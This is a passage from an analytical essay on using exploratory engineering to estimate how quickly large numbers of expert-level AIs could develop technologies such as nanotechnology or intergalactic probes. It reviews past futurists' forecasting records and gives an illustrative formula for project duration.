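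Clarke was right about the orbit and the radio signals but much less reliable about how and when engineers would use them. In his letter, he predicted that the relay stations were "perhaps half a century ahead", and Denain and Ho say he was about 19 years ahead of events. He imagined stations with living quarters and a regular rocket service to bring supplies and relieve the crew. He also thought atomic-powered rockets would probably arrive in less than twenty years.

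*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives other examples of the method. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow someone to write an entire encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area than that. Several years before anyone built a computer, Alan Turing described what computers could and couldn't do.

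### Probes to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, used exploratory engineering to study why nobody has seen any aliens. If travel between galaxies is easy, aliens from millions of galaxies have had time to get here, and their absence is harder to explain. To find out how easy it is, Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether humanity could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach.

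They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that anyone can perform. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so they thought it reasonable that the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, could weigh 30 grams. They also kept a very cautious estimate of 500 tonnes, from a detailed design published in 1980.

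The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that automated machinery, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, would use up the planet in 31 years. If the swarm then put all its energy into launching probes, the launches would take at most six hours with 30-gram replicators and up to 11,400 years with 500-tonne replicators.

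Both times are trivial compared with the age of the universe, so the argument about aliens holds either way. But the launch time itself changes about 17-million-fold depending on the assumed mass of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were instead the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets that slow the probes down. If there were ten times as much large dust, reaching galaxies beyond our immediate neighbours would become problematic.

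Denain and Ho summarise the study as showing that humanity could launch such a project "within decades". Those decades begin only once fully automated industry exists, and Armstrong and Sandberg assumed only that AI and self-replicating machines would plausibly become available over the next few millennia. They also didn't specify how many AIs there would be or how long the AIs would take to invent the probe. Making the AIs think a thousand times faster wouldn't change the 31 years, because the calculation doesn't include their speed. The study therefore illustrates the first and third steps of the proposal but omits the second.

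### The record of past futurists

Denain and Ho admit that they chose rockets and satellites because those predictions succeeded, and that the record might look far worse if it included all the failures. Compiling a full list would be hard, because a design that nobody has built, such as those published in *Nanosystems* in 1992, may be impossible, unprofitable or just early.

Studies of ordinary long-range forecasts have a similar difficulty. In the Open Philanthropy report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. He also says most arguments he has seen about whether long-range forecasting is feasible are purely anecdotal.

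In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid choosing only successful predictions. He asked the company Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century, who are famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages below exclude predictions too ambiguous to score.

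| | All predictions | Only about what technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

Karnofsky thought this was a decent record for people who had put little effort into their predictions. He acknowledged that there is no clear standard for "fine", since it depends on how hard the predictions were. Linch (2022) summarises a long review by Dan Luu, which concluded instead that futurists' record is quite bad.

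All three writers did better when they predicted only what technology could do, although Asimov's percentage is based on only 15 predictions. This fits Muehlhauser's impression in an earlier post, *Futurism’s Track Record*, that futurists have been far better at predicting what will be feasible than when it will arrive. He thought they were often too optimistic about dates and poor at guessing which inventions would make commercial sense.

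Denain and Ho argue that their task is easier than most futurism because it mainly requires a plausible route to a technology, not a date. Researchers wouldn't have to predict when the AI will arrive or whether anyone will fund the project, which removes a lot of uncertainty. But Denain and Ho's third step still requires them to estimate how long the AIs would take to do the engineering, and exploratory engineering provides little help with that.

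The economist Robin Hanson had made this criticism of Drexler in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson admired *Nanosystems* and thought little in it was likely to be very wrong. But he pointed out that Drexler's conclusions would still hold if technology kept growing at its current rate for a few more centuries, or if it slowed tenfold and took millennia. He guessed that the field had come 10–30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant rate, his percentages give 63 to 243 more years. One reader replied that this was accurate if human minds did the work, but that advanced machine intelligence could well speed it up. Neither Hanson nor the reader specified how much AI would be involved or how large the speed-up would be, which the second step of the proposal would require.

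### What an estimate would look like

The form of such an estimate doesn't depend on the technology. Suppose *N* AIs, each as good as a human expert, think *s* times as fast as people. The researchers would have to estimate four things about the project:

- *W*, the total amount of thinking, in years of work by one human expert.
- *C*, the longest chain of thinking in which each step needs the result of the one before, in years at human speed.
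- *E*, the longest chain of experiments, in years.
- *B*, the time needed to build laboratories and factories, in years.

If the thinking, experiments and building happen one after another, then

time = (the larger of *W* ÷ (*N* × *s*) and *C* ÷ *s*) + *E* + *B*.

The numbers below are invented and don't describe any real technology. *W* is 10 million years, *C* is 20, *E* is 3 and *B* is 2.

| Number of AIs | Speed | Thinking | Experiments and building | Total |
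|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Human | 1,000 years | 5 years | 1,005 years |
| 1 million | Human | 20 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1 billion | Human | 20 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1 million | 100 times human | 0.2 years | 5 years | 5.2 years |
| 1 billion | 100 times human | 0.2 years | 5 years | 5.2 years |

Going from a million AIs to a billion saves no time, because the extra workers would be waiting for others' results. Making a million AIs a hundred times faster saves almost 20 years. With that speedup, experiments and building take up nearly all the remaining time, as in the earlier nanotechnology calculation.

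A large workforce also makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in *W*, the total amount of thinking. If *W* were a hundred times larger, a million AIs at human speed would need 1,005 years instead of 25, but a billion would still need 25. Researchers who assume a billion AIs can therefore accept a very rough figure for *W* and concentrate on the other three quantities.

### From expert-level AI to smarter AI

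Denain and Ho argue that researchers can start with AI that is easier to imagine than a superintelligence. This is their answer to the objection that nobody can estimate how long a superintelligence would need, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Suppose there were a billion AIs at the level of TED-AI, able to match the best experts in nearly any cognitive work. If someone could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could surely do it too. Economists reason this way when they ask how fast the economy would grow if AI merely matched human abilities.

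This holds only if the smarter AIs are at least as good as the expert-level AIs at everything the project needs. AI abilities have been spiky: very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. AI reached gold-medal standard in mathematics while robots were still slow at folding laundry. An AI might be brilliant at designing molecules but worse than its predecessor at noticing a contaminated sample. The expert-level AIs could fail for the same reason, because being expert at "virtually all" tasks allows for exceptions, and the project might depend on one of them.

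Smarter AIs might also need more computing power, so there might not be a billion of them. Both problems are smaller if the expert-level AIs are still available, since a smarter AI could delegate to them whatever they do better. The inference is therefore sound for a civilisation that has both kinds of AI, provided it has enough chips and the AIs are willing to do the work.

If a billion expert-level AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones presumably could too. But if the expert-level AIs couldn't, smarter ones might still manage it by finding a method that needs fewer experiments. It would also be hard to establish that the expert-level AIs couldn't do it, because the people making the estimate would be far less capable than that workforce. Their failure to find a quick route would be weak evidence that none exists.

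Researchers who publish a negative estimate should state which part of the project took too long and whether greater intelligence could shorten it. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so no AI, however intelligent, could get a probe there within three years of launching it. If the obstacle is three years of experiments, however, a smarter AI might not need all of them. Denain and Ho expect negative results to be useful mainly because they would direct the debate towards specific abilities.

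Some disagreements would remain even with a very good estimate. People who regard AI as a normal technology could accept every number in it and still doubt that anyone would give a billion AIs the laboratories. This fits Fisher and Severini's view that such disputes are mainly about how technology changes, not about the technologies themselves. An estimate would help more with the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Amodei, which is largely about how small *E* could become.
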